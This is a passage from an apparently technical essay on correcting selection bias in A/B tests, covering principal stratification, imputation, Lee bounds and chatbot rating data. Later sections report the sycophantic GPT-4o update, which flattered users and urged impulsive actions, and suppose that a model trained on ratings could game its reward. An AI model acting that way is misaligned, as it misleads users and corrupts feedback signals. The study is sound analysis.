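| Volume of notifications | 67.79% | 68.24% | −2.11 (p = 0.03) | 0.70 (p = 0.43) | −0.11 (p = 0.91) |
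| Algorithm for notifications | 54.25% | 54.35% | 1.87 (p = 0.02) | 0.94 (p = 0.17) | 0.26 (p = 0.75) |
| A change of unspecified kind | 85.24% | 85.05% | −0.77 (p = 0.59) | −0.30 (p = 0.83) | −0.31 (p = 0.83) |
| Chat notifications | 89.32% | 89.39% | 2.32 (p < 0.001) | 1.89 (p < 0.001) | 1.53 (p = 0.001) |

This is a better test than a balance check because it examines the outcome itself. The corrections removed two false alarms, although imputation left half of the estimated difference in the second row. In the last row, imputation removed only 19% of the difference and matching 34%, and both corrected estimates are still statistically significant.

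The shift in the chat experiment's average is hard to explain because so few users were missing. If the notifications only drove users away, the missing users would be about one in 1,300 of those with a value. To shift the average by 2.32, their values would have to differ from everyone else's by about 3,000, or three seconds if the metric is a delay in milliseconds. It seems more likely that larger numbers of users joined and left, almost cancelling out, or that the notifications did affect the metric after all. Neither would be detectable from device model and past activity.

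Adding more covariates made little difference in most of Snap's experiments. Snap also tried the Heckman correction, a standard method in economics that models selection and the outcome together. It performed poorly because it assumes that the errors in the two are jointly normal. Snap also found that bounds were of limited use.

Results at Snap also depended on the unit of analysis. The industry usually pools every recorded event, which gives the most weight to active users, who tend to own better phones. Xie and colleagues compared this with weighting each user equally, using 8,338 metrics from 152 experiments. The two methods' results differed in significance or direction in about 10% of cases.

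### Predicted requests for AI feedback

The Spotify and Snap studies were missing some outcomes, while a study of tutor training was missing information about who in the control group would have engaged. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students learning to tutor. In each of seven short online lessons, some learners could request feedback on a practice answer from the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the control group could not. Both groups received ordinary corrective feedback and took the same test at the end.

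Let S indicate whether a learner requests the AI feedback. Learners in the control group cannot request it, so S(0) = 0 for everyone and learners fall into only two principal strata, those who would request feedback if offered it and those who would not. The provider can tell them apart in the treatment arm but not in the control arm.

Learners received AI feedback in 568 of the 1,671 lesson completions where it was available. They scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the final test than everyone else (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19), but people who ask for feedback may be more diligent anyway. To adjust for this, Thomas and colleagues fitted a regression in the treatment arm that predicted each person's number of feedback requests from measures such as number of attempts, time spent and length of answers. They then applied this regression to the control group and used the predicted requests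 as a covariate in a regression for test scores.

Google had already used a similar approach for app updates, which many users install late or never. Percival (2018), in *Compliance bias in mobile experiments*, modelled which users in the treatment arm upgraded, then compared them with control users who had a similar predicted chance of upgrading. He calculated the effect early in the rollout and again after almost everyone who would upgrade had done so. The two sets of estimates were close, which supports the method if the effect of the update did not change over time.

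Using predicted engagement in a regression is different from using it as a weight. Suppose the control group contains equal numbers of two kinds of learner:

| Control learners | Predicted share who would request feedback | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Write short answers | 20% | 70 |
| Write long answers | 60% | 74 |

Principal-score weighting assumes principal ignorability within each row, so it estimates the requesters' average score without feedback as (0.2 × 70 + 0.6 × 74)/0.8 = 73. A simple regression instead assumes that the average scores of requesters and non-requesters can differ from each other but don't vary with answer length. Under that assumption, the 4-point gap between the rows is due entirely to the second row having 40 percentage points more requesters, so requesters would average 78 without feedback and non-requesters 68.

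If requesters average 80 with feedback, the estimated benefit is 7 points with weighting and 2 with regression. The data cannot show which is right. *GEEPERs* (Sales, Vanacore and Ottmar, 2022) generalizes the regression method so that it can include other covariates. This method doesn't assume principal ignorability, but it does assume that the regression correctly describes how covariates relate to scores. Its standard errors include the uncertainty in predicted engagement, which an ordinary regression would ignore.

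In the tutor study, the estimated effect of offering feedback was −0.08 standard deviations for learners with average predicted requests (95% interval −0.17 to 0.01). It rose by 0.04 for each additional standard deviation of predicted requests (−0.04 to 0.12). On these estimates, the effect would reach zero only at two standard deviations above average. Neither estimate is statistically significant, so the pooled result offers little support for the claim in the paper's title.

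Separate analyses of the seven lessons found statistically significant results in two, 0.33 for giving effective praise and 0.28 for supporting a growth mindset. These figures estimate how much the benefit of feedback grows with predicted requests, not the average benefit to people who request it. Seven independent tests with no real effects would have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result and a 4% chance of producing two or more. The findings are worth following up, but they do not show that feedback generally helps those who choose it.

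The predictions may also be unreliable because Thomas and colleagues measured learners' attempts and time during the training, when the feedback option could already have affected both. Feedback invited learners to try the question again, so requesting it could have increased the number of attempts. A model trained on those learners might then underestimate how many requests similar people in the control group would have made. Behaviour in an earlier lesson, before any offer of feedback, would have been a safer predictor.

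Random assignment was incomplete as well, because some lessons offered feedback to everyone for a period. In the lesson on reacting to errors, 574 completions had the offer and 94 did not. Average scores were 59% with the offer and 73% without it. An optional button is unlikely to have lowered scores that much, so the groups probably differed in other ways. Restricting the analysis to periods when the platform randomised the offer would have removed this problem.

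Technical faults caused 15.7% of feedback requests to fail, which gave the study another possible comparison. If the faults were unrelated to the learners, people whose requests failed would be a good control group for people whose requests succeeded. Both groups had chosen to ask, so nobody would need to predict who would engage.

### Chatbots and AI assistants

Published applications to chatbots are scarce, and no study appears to have used principal scores to compare user ratings of two versions of an AI assistant. Outside chatbots, *Pseudo-strata learning via maximizing misclassification reward* (2025) estimates how clicking on ads affects a platform's revenue within principal strata defined by purchasing. It allows for people who would buy only under low engagement with the ads, and varies the odds ratio that links the two potential purchase decisions.

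The closest work on an AI assistant is *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), which reports A/B tests of a deployed software agent. The researchers collected at least 150 user ratings for each version and used a model to predict how users would have rated other conversations. Combining these predictions with the actual ratings produced more statistically significant differences than the ratings alone. This method makes fuller use of the data but, like Snap's imputation, depends on response ignorability.

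Trials of chatbots often find unequal dropout. In a vaccine trial, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), the odds of providing the main outcome were about half as high for parents assigned to either of two chatbots as for parents who received no message. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversation, three dropped out of an unrelated conversation, and none dropped out of a group that read a list of facts. The researchers kept the dropouts in the analysis by assuming their beliefs had not changed, and they also calculated bounds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) calculated bounds too, after finding unequal dropout in two of its four studies.

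Other studies estimate the effect of using an AI tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting this *complier effect* alongside the effect of being offered the tool. In *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (2026), researchers randomised when 759 business students were assigned to discuss a case with an AI system. They estimated the effect of a conversation of at least ten minutes on students who had one because of the assignment. The standard method, instrumental variables, divides the effect of assignment on the outcome by the effect of assignment on use. It assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through use. It also needs outcomes for everyone assigned, or a separate correction for missing outcomes.

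*The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) reports a Belgian classroom trial that randomly assigned 2,440 secondary students to learn about income tax with ordinary materials, a generic chatbot or a chatbot tailored to their curriculum. The tailored chatbot raised completion by 9.7 percentage points and the generic one lowered it by 5.0, although the completion rates given for each arm in the working paper's text don't match those in its tables. Only 617 of the 2,440 students supplied complete data for the test straight after the lesson.

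Among students with recorded results, the tailored chatbot seemed to improve retention two months later by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. When Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte included everyone and set missing outcomes to zero, the estimate was −0.03, with a standard error of 0.26. For learning measured immediately after the lesson, the same approach gave a gain of 0.036 standard deviations. This approach assumes that students who dropped out learned nothing, which the researchers consider conservative.

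The researchers also report a complier effect of 0.36 standard deviations on retention, but they calculated it from only the 141 students with a follow-up score. All of those students had completed their lesson, so the ones assigned to the tailored chatbot were exactly the ones who completed its module. With no dropouts to correct for, the instrumental-variable method in effect repeated the comparison of students who finished. That would explain why its estimate is so close to the raw estimate, which the researchers attribute to selection bias.

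## Why chatbot ratings break ignorable selection

Both kinds of weighting assume that users who rate are, on average, as satisfied as similar users who don't. This is hard to believe of a rating button, because people press it to report that they are pleased or annoyed. Their satisfaction then affects whether they rate, and covariates recorded before the reply can't fully explain who rates.

Most users never rate a chatbot's replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that developers using a chat assistant at Google rated about 0.6% of its replies, in about 2% of conversations. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs up or down to fewer than 2% of the reports that two AI research tools produced. The researchers measured success by clicks on links, partly because at least 15% of one tool's reports drew a click.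 But satisfied readers may also click more links, so using a more frequent signal does not make selection ignorable.

### Satisfied users who become readier to click

Suppose a new version of an assistant closes its answers more warmly and is otherwise the same. It satisfies exactly the same 70% of users as the old version. Dissatisfied users have a 6% chance of rating either version, but the warmer tone raises satisfied users' chance from 2% to 4%:

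| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs up | 140 (2%) | 280 (4%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs down | 180 (6%) | 180 (6%) |
| Positive share of ratings | 43.8% | 60.9% |

The positive share rises by 17 points, nearly five standard errors, although nobody is more satisfied than before.

Covariates help less than one might hope. Suppose the first message reveals whether a user has an easy task or a hard one. Half the users have each kind, and the assistant satisfies 90% of those with easy tasks and 50% of those with hard ones. Few real covariates would predict satisfaction so well. Applying both weighting methods gives:

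| Method | Whose satisfaction it estimates | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | All users | +12.9 points | 0 |
| Principal-score weighting | Always-engaged users | +13.4 points | 0 |

Weighting removes only about a quarter of the false gain because, within each kind of task, satisfied users still became more willing to rate. The new version's extra raters are therefore all satisfied.

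The diagnostics would not reveal the mistake. Engagement rises from 2.4% to 4.2% for easy tasks and from 4% to 5% for hard ones, which is consistent with monotonicity. After principal-score weighting, users with easy tasks make up 37.5% of raters in both arms, so the balance check passes. Principal ignorability fails, but the balance check cannot detect this because it compares the mix of tasks, not satisfaction.

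A short formula shows where the error comes from. Let q be the share of users who are satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user rates, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user rates. Then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}.$$

In the example, q/(1 − q) is 7/3 for both versions, but a/b rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down doubles.

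If a/b were the same for both versions, it would cancel when the provider divided one version's ratio by the other's. Suppose actual satisfaction rose from 70% to 75%, with a/b fixed at 1/3. The positive share of ratings would rise from 43.8% to 50%. Both percentages would be far too low, but the odds of a positive rating and the odds of satisfaction would both grow by a factor of 1.29. So a comparison of the odds can still be accurate when dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings than satisfied ones, provided that the new version doesn't change a/b. That is hard to assume when the provider is testing a change to the assistant's manner, because flattery may well make satisfied users more likely to leave a rating.

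### Users who stop complaining because the assistant helped them

The always-engaged effect can also mislead when the analyst estimates it correctly. Suppose that only dissatisfied users ever rate, and that one in ten of them does. The old version leaves 3,000 of 10,000 users dissatisfied, and an intervention satisfies 1,000 of those:

| Users per 10,000 | Old version | New version | Rate the old version | Rate the new version |
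|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Satisfied | Satisfied | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | Dissatisfied | Satisfied | 100 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Dissatisfied | Dissatisfied | 200 | 200 |

Satisfaction rises from 70% to 80%, but the effect on the always-engaged is zero. They are the 200 people in the bottom row who complain about both versions. The 100 complainers whom the intervention helped engage only under the old version, so this effect excludes their improvement.

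All the assumptions behind this estimate hold. Monotonicity holds in its reversed form because nobody rates only the new version. Principal ignorability holds because people who would rate either version and people who would rate only the old one are equally dissatisfied with the old one. The method therefore correctly estimates the effect for people who would rate either version, but by construction, that group includes nobody whom the intervention helped.

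The outcome rarely comes before selection in the medical trials for which statisticians developed the method. In those trials, a patient must survive before researchers can measure quality of life. With a rating button, the user is satisfied or dissatisfied first and then decides whether to rate. The pair S(0), S(1) therefore carries information about Y(0) and Y(1), and choosing people who would rate both versions tends to exclude people whose satisfaction differs between them.

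The distortion is smaller when satisfied users sometimes rate. If 2% of satisfied users did, and anyone who would rate when satisfied would also rate when dissatisfied, there would be 360 always-engaged users. The intervention would help 20 of them, an effect of 5.6 points, while the effect across all users would still be 10 points.

Counting complaints per assigned user does better in this example, with thumbs down falling from 3 to 2 per 100 users. But the same fall could occur if the new version satisfied nobody and led a third of complainers to decide that complaining was pointless.

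### A test on simulated ratings

To measure how badly corrections perform, researchers need data on everyone's satisfaction. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, built such a test at Cisco. They started with 20,000 replies from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored each reply out of 10, and counted users as satisfied if the score was at least 7, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics, discarded the half that fit no topic, and simulated which users would rate.

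In each topic, satisfied users rated at a rate drawn at random between 2% and 12%. Dissatisfied users' rate was up to ten times as high, with the multiple also varying by topic. About 17% of interactions received a rating, far more than most real products get. The estimates were:

| Method | Estimated satisfaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average of ratings | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
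| Bayesian model, response rates vary by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Bayesian model, same response rates in every topic | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Bayesian model, response rates vary by topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

A Bayesian model combines the data with a *prior*, a statement of which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. The last model used informative priors about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. Its estimate was the closest to the true value, and only its interval contained that value. The model that assumed the same response rates everywhere gave the narrowest interval, and its estimate was off by 22 points.

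Morandi and Viswanathan then varied how much more readily dissatisfied users could respond. The entries are errors in percentage points:

| Largest possible multiple | Raw average | Inverse probability weighting | Informative priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (topic alone matters) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In the first row, satisfied and dissatisfied users in the same topic are equally likely to rate, so response ignorability holds by design and weighting is nearly exact. The model with informative priors does worst there because its priors give high probability to complaints being over-represented. When satisfaction affects response, weighting by topic leaves most of the error. Differences between topics cause little of the bias in this simulation, as the raw average's small error in the first row shows.

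### Two counts and three unknowns

More ratings would not have rescued the models with weak priors. For each topic, the data supply two counts, thumbs up and thumbs down, out of a known number of interactions n. On average,

$$\text{thumbs up}=n\,q\,a,\qquad \text{thumbs down}=n\,(1-q)\,b.$$

These are two equations with three unknowns: satisfaction q and the two response rates a and b. The new version in the first worked example drew 280 thumbs up and 180 thumbs down from 10,000 users, and all of these explanations fit perfectly:

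| Users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| 70% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 3.1% | 18.0% |

Inverse probability weighting sets a = b, which gives 60.9%. A weak prior does little to constrain how a and b relate, so the answer depends on details of the prior that the analyst may not have meant to matter.

Checking which model predicts the ratings best doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can closely describe the users who click and still be badly wrong about everyone else. Morandi and Viswanathan compared models by how well each predicted data left out of its fit. The model with informative priors scored −133.6 and a simpler one that set a = b scored −134.7, a difference well within chance, but their errors in estimating satisfaction were 8 and 26 points, respectively.

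The success of the informative priors therefore depends on where they came from. The prior for a, the satisfied users' response rate, was centred on 7%, which was also the average rate in the simulator, where it was drawn uniformly from 2% to 12%. Given this average, the Bayesian model is unnecessary. About 4.4% of interactions received a thumbs up, and dividing that by 7% gives satisfaction of roughly 62%, which is closer to the truth than the model's estimate. The test shows that a provider can correct its ratings if it already knows how readily satisfied users respond, but it does not show how the provider could find that out.

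Morandi and Viswanathan propose setting the priors from a product's dashboard data. The provider assumes that about half of users are satisfied, doubles the thumbs-up rate to get a, and uses the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up as b/a. They argue that this is not circular because the priors are wide and any plausible level of satisfaction would give broadly similar values. For example, if 5% of interactions get a thumbs up, satisfaction between 30% and 70% would put a between 7% and 17%.

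But the recipe sets a and b to the values that make q one half, whatever the counts are. For the 280 thumbs up and 180 thumbs down, it gives 5.6% and 3.6%, the first row of the table. Wide priors add uncertainty around that 50%, but the counts do little to move the estimate. In all 50 repetitions of the main simulation, the interval contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide. Such an interval fairly describes the uncertainty, but it is almost useless to a team deciding whether a new version is three points better.

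They also suggest setting the priors once and reusing them for later versions of the model, as long as the rating button stays the same. In the first worked example, satisfied users' response rate doubled even though the button stayed the same. A provider that knew the old rates exactly and reused them would calculate that 280 thumbs up, at a rate of 2%, came from 14,000 satisfied users, when there were only 10,000 users in total. A smaller change in the response rate would produce a wrong but believable answer.

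### Learning from what users copy

Some developers avoid rating buttons and learn from ordinary behaviour, such as copying a reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such behaviour to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people like a reply and then guides the training of an assistant. A copied reply is probably good, but an uncopied reply may be bad, or good but not worth copying. People often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy friendly conversation.

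Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts replies into four groups:

| Group | User likes the reply | User acts on liking it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | A copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No copy |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No copy |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No copy |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a principal stratification perspective, but these groups are defined by Y and S under a single version, whereas Frangakis and Rubin define principal strata by S(0) and S(1) together. A user who would copy neither version's reply is in one principal stratum, the never-engaged, even if she likes one reply and dislikes the other. ImplicitRM also has no assigned versions to compare, and it estimates what people like, not the effect of a change.

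ImplicitRM trains two models together, one for the chance that a user likes a reply and one for the chance that the user acts. Suppose their current estimates for a reply are 60% and 50%, so the chance of a copy is 30%. If the user did not copy it, three groups remain possible, with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 20% before rescaling. Only the 30% group likes the reply, so it counts as 30/70 ≈ 43% liked and 57% disliked. ImplicitRM retrains both models on these partial labels, recalculates the groups and repeats, much like the EM algorithm for principal scores.

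Copy data have the same problem as the rating button in a simpler form, with one observed rate and two unknowns. A 30% chance of a copy is equally consistent with 60% of users liking a reply and half of those copying it, or with 30% liking it and all of them copying it. The likelihood depends only on the product of the two probabilities, so swapping the two models' predictions would not change the fit. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are correct, but copy data alone can't establish that they are.

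The experiments used three public datasets with known labels, from which Wang and colleagues simulated copying. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explained:

| Dataset | Uncopied counted as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

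ImplicitRM scored highest on all three, although competing methods had a smaller average absolute error on the first two. The researchers also used the reward models to train a version of the language model Qwen2.5. Its rate of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 84% with the naive reward model, 91% with the best competitor, and 93% with ImplicitRM.

These are good results for a training method, but they provide little evidence about measuring real users' satisfaction. The simulated users always acted on replies they liked and acted on the others half the time. The researchers then adjusted the share of liked replies that were copied, choosing those replies at random. As described, this makes the copied replies a random sample of the liked ones, without the difference between facts and friendly conversation that motivated the method.

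The theory also assumes that liking and acting are unrelated once the prompt and reply are known, but in the simulation, acting depends directly on liking. The simulation is consistent with this assumption only because the datasets give each reply a single fixed label. Real users disagree about the same reply, and those who like it may be the ones who act.

### Do complaints dominate?

Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to rate than satisfied ones, and cite industry surveys in which negative feedback outnumbers positive by a ratio of 1.5 to 6. By contrast, most ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which sampled more than 560,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The positive share was 75.7% in October 2024, 73.4% in November and 72.8% in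 December. By October 2025 it had risen to 83.7%, or about five thumbs up for every thumbs down.

This rules out the surveys' ratio as a default for every chatbot, but not the assumption about who rates. If 75% of ratings are positive, the formula allows any of these:

| Who is readier to rate | Share of users satisfied |
|---|---|
| Dissatisfied users, by 2.5 times | 88% |
| Neither | 75% |
| Satisfied users, by 3 times | 50% |

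The top row uses the centre of Morandi and Viswanathan's prior, and the bottom row uses their dashboard recipe. A provider could follow their advice either way, and the two estimates from the same ratings would differ by 38 points.

The rise over the year is equally ambiguous. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down grew by a factor of 1.9, almost the same as in the worked example where satisfaction never changed. Claude improved over this period, so some of the rise probably reflects greater satisfaction. But Sharma and colleagues warn that the people who give ratings are self-selected and may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may leave ratings to report them. The share of rated conversations about software development also fell during the year, while the share about personal matters grew.

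This record also has no random assignment, unlike an A/B test, so the ratings reflect changes in who used Claude as well as changes in who rated it. Measuring how much of the rise came from satisfaction would require data from the users who didn't rate, which Anthropic's ratings don't include.

### When approval does not measure benefit

Sharma and colleagues collected the ratings to study how often conversations with Claude could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that were not their own, or with actions that did not reflect their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. It includes cases where the assistant confirms a user's theory of persecution, calls a partner toxic, or writes messages that the user sends word for word. A language model classified each conversation, and the researchers compared the ratings.

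Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average. The pattern held across subject areas. A further comparison looked at conversations where the harm seemed to have happened:

| Sign in the conversation | Positive share compared with the average |
|---|---|
| User adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User made a moral judgement against their own values | Substantially lower |
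| User took an action against their own values | Substantially lower |

Signs of the last two often include regret, as when someone writes that a message the assistant drafted "wasn't me". A person who has come to believe something false usually doesn't regret it, because the belief still seems true to them.

Selection could explain part of this. People in an emotional conversation may be more likely to leave a rating when they are pleased, which would raise the share of positive ratings without any increase in satisfaction. Sharma and colleagues note that a rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. But even if every user left a rating, approval would be a poor measure of whether the conversation did them good, because someone might approve of an answer that misled them.

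*Selection* concerns who rates, while *validity* concerns whether the rating measures what the provider cares about. Suppose all 10,000 users in each arm rate. The old version earns 7,000 thumbs up and the new one 8,000, because 1,000 more people hear that their bad business plans are brilliant. There is no selection problem, and approval really did rise by 10 points. If those 1,000 people then lose money on their plans, the new version has harmed them. If some ratings were missing, a perfect correction for selection would recover the same 10-point rise, making the provider more confident that the harmful version was better.

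OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update mainly concerns validity. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. It believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

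Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good results on its standard evaluations and in the A/B test, and launched the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The A/B test may have measured their approval accurately and still have been the wrong basis for the decision. The testers were few and their judgement was subjective, but they were assessing whether the model behaved well, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not measure.

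Selection may have made the problem worse. If flattery made satisfied users more likely to leave a rating, the update would have gained thumbs up the same way the warmer assistant did in the first worked example. This is more serious when developers train on ratings, because a model could then earn a higher reward by getting satisfied users to rate it, without satisfying anyone new.

The two problems need different remedies. Contacting a random sample of silent users would help show whether raters are representative, but people who enjoyed being flattered would probably say so in a survey too. To address validity, the provider has to change what Y measures, for example by asking people a month later whether they regret acting on the advice, or by having experts check whether it was sound. OpenAI has said it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block launches over behavioural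 problems even when A/B tests look good.

It also plans an optional early testing phase for people who want to give feedback. Randomly assigning these volunteers to versions would allow a fair comparison among them. But people who sign up to criticise an assistant may be unusually alert to flattery, and their reactions would then be a poor guide to how flattery affects someone who came for reassurance.

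## Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When satisfaction affects who rates, analysts can use the ratings to find a range of possible values for the always-engaged effect, but not a single estimate. In 2009 the economist David Lee showed how to calculate such a range, assuming random assignment and monotonicity but nothing about how the groups' outcomes compare. The ends of the range are known as *Lee's bounds*.

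### Trimming the new version's raters

Under monotonicity, all 600 raters of the old version are always-engaged, so their 75% satisfaction needs no correction. The 900 raters of the new version are a mixture, and the share of them who are newly engaged is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=\frac{9\%-6\%}{9\%}=\frac13,$$

or 300 people. Kurisu, Okamoto and Otsu (2026), in *Lee Bounds for Random Objects*, write the mixture as an equation. With π = p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub> for the always-engaged share,

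$$P(Y\le y\mid Z=1,S=1)=\pi\,P(Y(1)\le y\mid \text{always})+(1-\pi)\,P(Y(1)\le y\mid \text{new only}).$$

The provider knows the left side and π, but neither distribution on the right. At one extreme, the newly engaged are the 300 most satisfied raters. At the other, they are the 300 least satisfied. Trimming 300 ratings from the top and then from the bottom gives the two limits:

| If the 300 newly engaged are | Positive among the other 600 | Always-engaged effect |
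|---|---|---|
| 300 of the 660 satisfied raters | 360 (60%) | 60 − 75 = −15 points |
| All 240 dissatisfied raters and 60 satisfied ones | 600 (100%) | 100 − 75 = +25 points |

Every value between −15 and +25 fits the data. The limits have standard errors of about 3.5 and 1.8 points. A larger test would shrink these errors, but the 40-point gap between the limits would remain. If the new version reduced engagement instead, the analyst would trim the old version's raters.

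For thumbs up and thumbs down there is a shortcut. Let u<sub>z</sub> and d<sub>z</sub> be the thumbs up and thumbs down per assigned user under version z. The bounds are then

$$\frac{d_0-d_1}{p_0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{u_1-u_0}{p_0},$$

unless they imply satisfaction below 0% or above 100%. In the running example, the lower bound is (1.5 − 2.4)/6 = −15 points. The upper one would be +35, but satisfaction can rise only 25 points from 75%. So when engagement rises, Lee's bounds can establish a benefit only if thumbs down per assigned user fall, and a harm only if thumbs up per assigned user fall. Here both rose, which leaves the sign open.

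The warmer assistant from the last section satisfied no additional users but doubled the rate at which satisfied users clicked. Bounds handle this case better than principal-score weighting, which gave a false gain of 13.4 points. Because the number of thumbs down did not change, Lee's lower bound is exactly zero, which is the true effect. The upper bound is +43.8 points.

But bounds do not help if they are for the wrong estimand. For the intervention that satisfied a third of complainers, Lee's lower and upper bounds are both zero, which is correct for the always-engaged but omits the 10-point gain in satisfaction among all users.

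### Trimming within groups of users

The first calculation allowed all 300 newly engaged raters to be frequent users, but the response rates show that only 100 of them are. Trimming each type of user separately respects this:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters of the new version | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Positive ratings | 480 | 180 | 660 |
| Ratings to trim | 100 | 200 | 300 |
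| Positive after trimming from the top | 380 of 500 | 0 of 100 | 380 of 600 (63.3%) |
| Positive after trimming from the bottom | 480 of 500 | 100 of 100 | 580 of 600 (96.7%) |

The always-engaged effect now lies between −11.7 and +21.7 points. It is much less certain for occasional users, whose response rate tripled, than for frequent users. The bounds are −50 to +50 points for occasional users and −4 to +16 for frequent users. A provider could report the effect for frequent users separately.

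Lee proved that using covariates this way never widens the bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) explains which covariates narrow them most. If the unexplained variation in outcomes is the same for every kind of user, the gap between the bounds is proportional to the standard deviation of that variation. Covariates that predicted satisfaction perfectly would close the gap, because everyone in a group would have the same outcome and it would not matter whom the analyst trimmed. Under further conditions, the gap also narrows when the share of newly engaged raters varies more between groups.

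Simple trimming can use only a few groups, since each needs raters in both arms. Semenova replaces the groups with machine-learned models of engagement and of the outcome's quantiles. Her theory requires a continuous outcome, so it suits graded scores better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) provides bounds for randomised experiments that are wider when the outcome model is poor, but still valid.

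### Worst-case bounds without monotonicity

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about who rates. Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in the 1990s, and Lee built on their work. To bound the effect for all users, the analyst fills in every missing rating with the worst possible value in one arm and the best possible value in the other:

| | Fewest satisfied users | Most satisfied users |
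|---|---|---|
| Old version | 450 | 450 + 9,400 = 9,850 |
| New version | 660 | 660 + 9,100 = 9,760 |

The effect for everyone therefore lies between 6.6 − 98.5 = −91.9 points and 97.6 − 4.5 = +93.1 points. The gap of 185 points is the sum of the two non-response rates, 94% and 91%. If 90% of users in each arm responded, the gap would be 20 points. Bounds of this kind might suit a survey with good follow-up, but they are too wide to be useful for a rating button.

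For the always-engaged, the situation is worse still, because without monotonicity the group could be empty. A compromise is to allow a limited number of exceptions. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) develops bounds for cases where researchers believe that only a small fraction of people deviate from monotonicity. The table shows the basic idea for the running example, trimming both arms and ignoring covariates:

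| Users per 10,000 who would rate only the old version | Always-engaged | Possible effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | −15 to +25 |
| 50 | 550 | −25 to +27 |
| 100 | 500 | −38 to +30 |
| 300 | 300 | −80 to +50 |
| 450 | 150 | −100 to +100 |

In the third row, for example, 500 of the new version's 900 raters are always-engaged, and at least 260 of them (52%) must be satisfied with the new version. Up to 450 (90%) could have been satisfied with the old version, so the lower limit is 52 − 90 = −38. Just 1% of users switching the wrong way adds 28 points to the range.

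### Replacing ignorability with a ratio

Bounds allow the newly engaged to be as different from the always-engaged as the data permit, while principal ignorability allows no difference in average satisfaction at all. Sensitivity analysis covers the ground in between. Ding and Lu replace the assumption of equal averages with a ratio that the analyst chooses:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{E[Y(1)\mid U=\text{new only},X]}{E[Y(1)\mid U=\text{always},X]}.$$

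They assume that this ratio is the same for every kind of user. Each rater of the new version then gets the weight

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(x)+\varepsilon\,\{p_1(x)-p_0(x)\}}\bigg/\frac{p_0}{p_1},$$

which reduces to the ordinary principal-score weight when ε = 1. If ε is above one, the newly engaged are more satisfied, so the always-engaged must be less satisfied than the average rater like them, and the weight falls. The analyst should keep the divisor p<sub>0</sub>/p<sub>1</sub> instead of dividing by the sum of the weights, which would cancel part of this correction.

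In the running example, estimated satisfaction with the new version among the always-engaged is

$$\frac{4}{5+\varepsilon}+\frac{0.3}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

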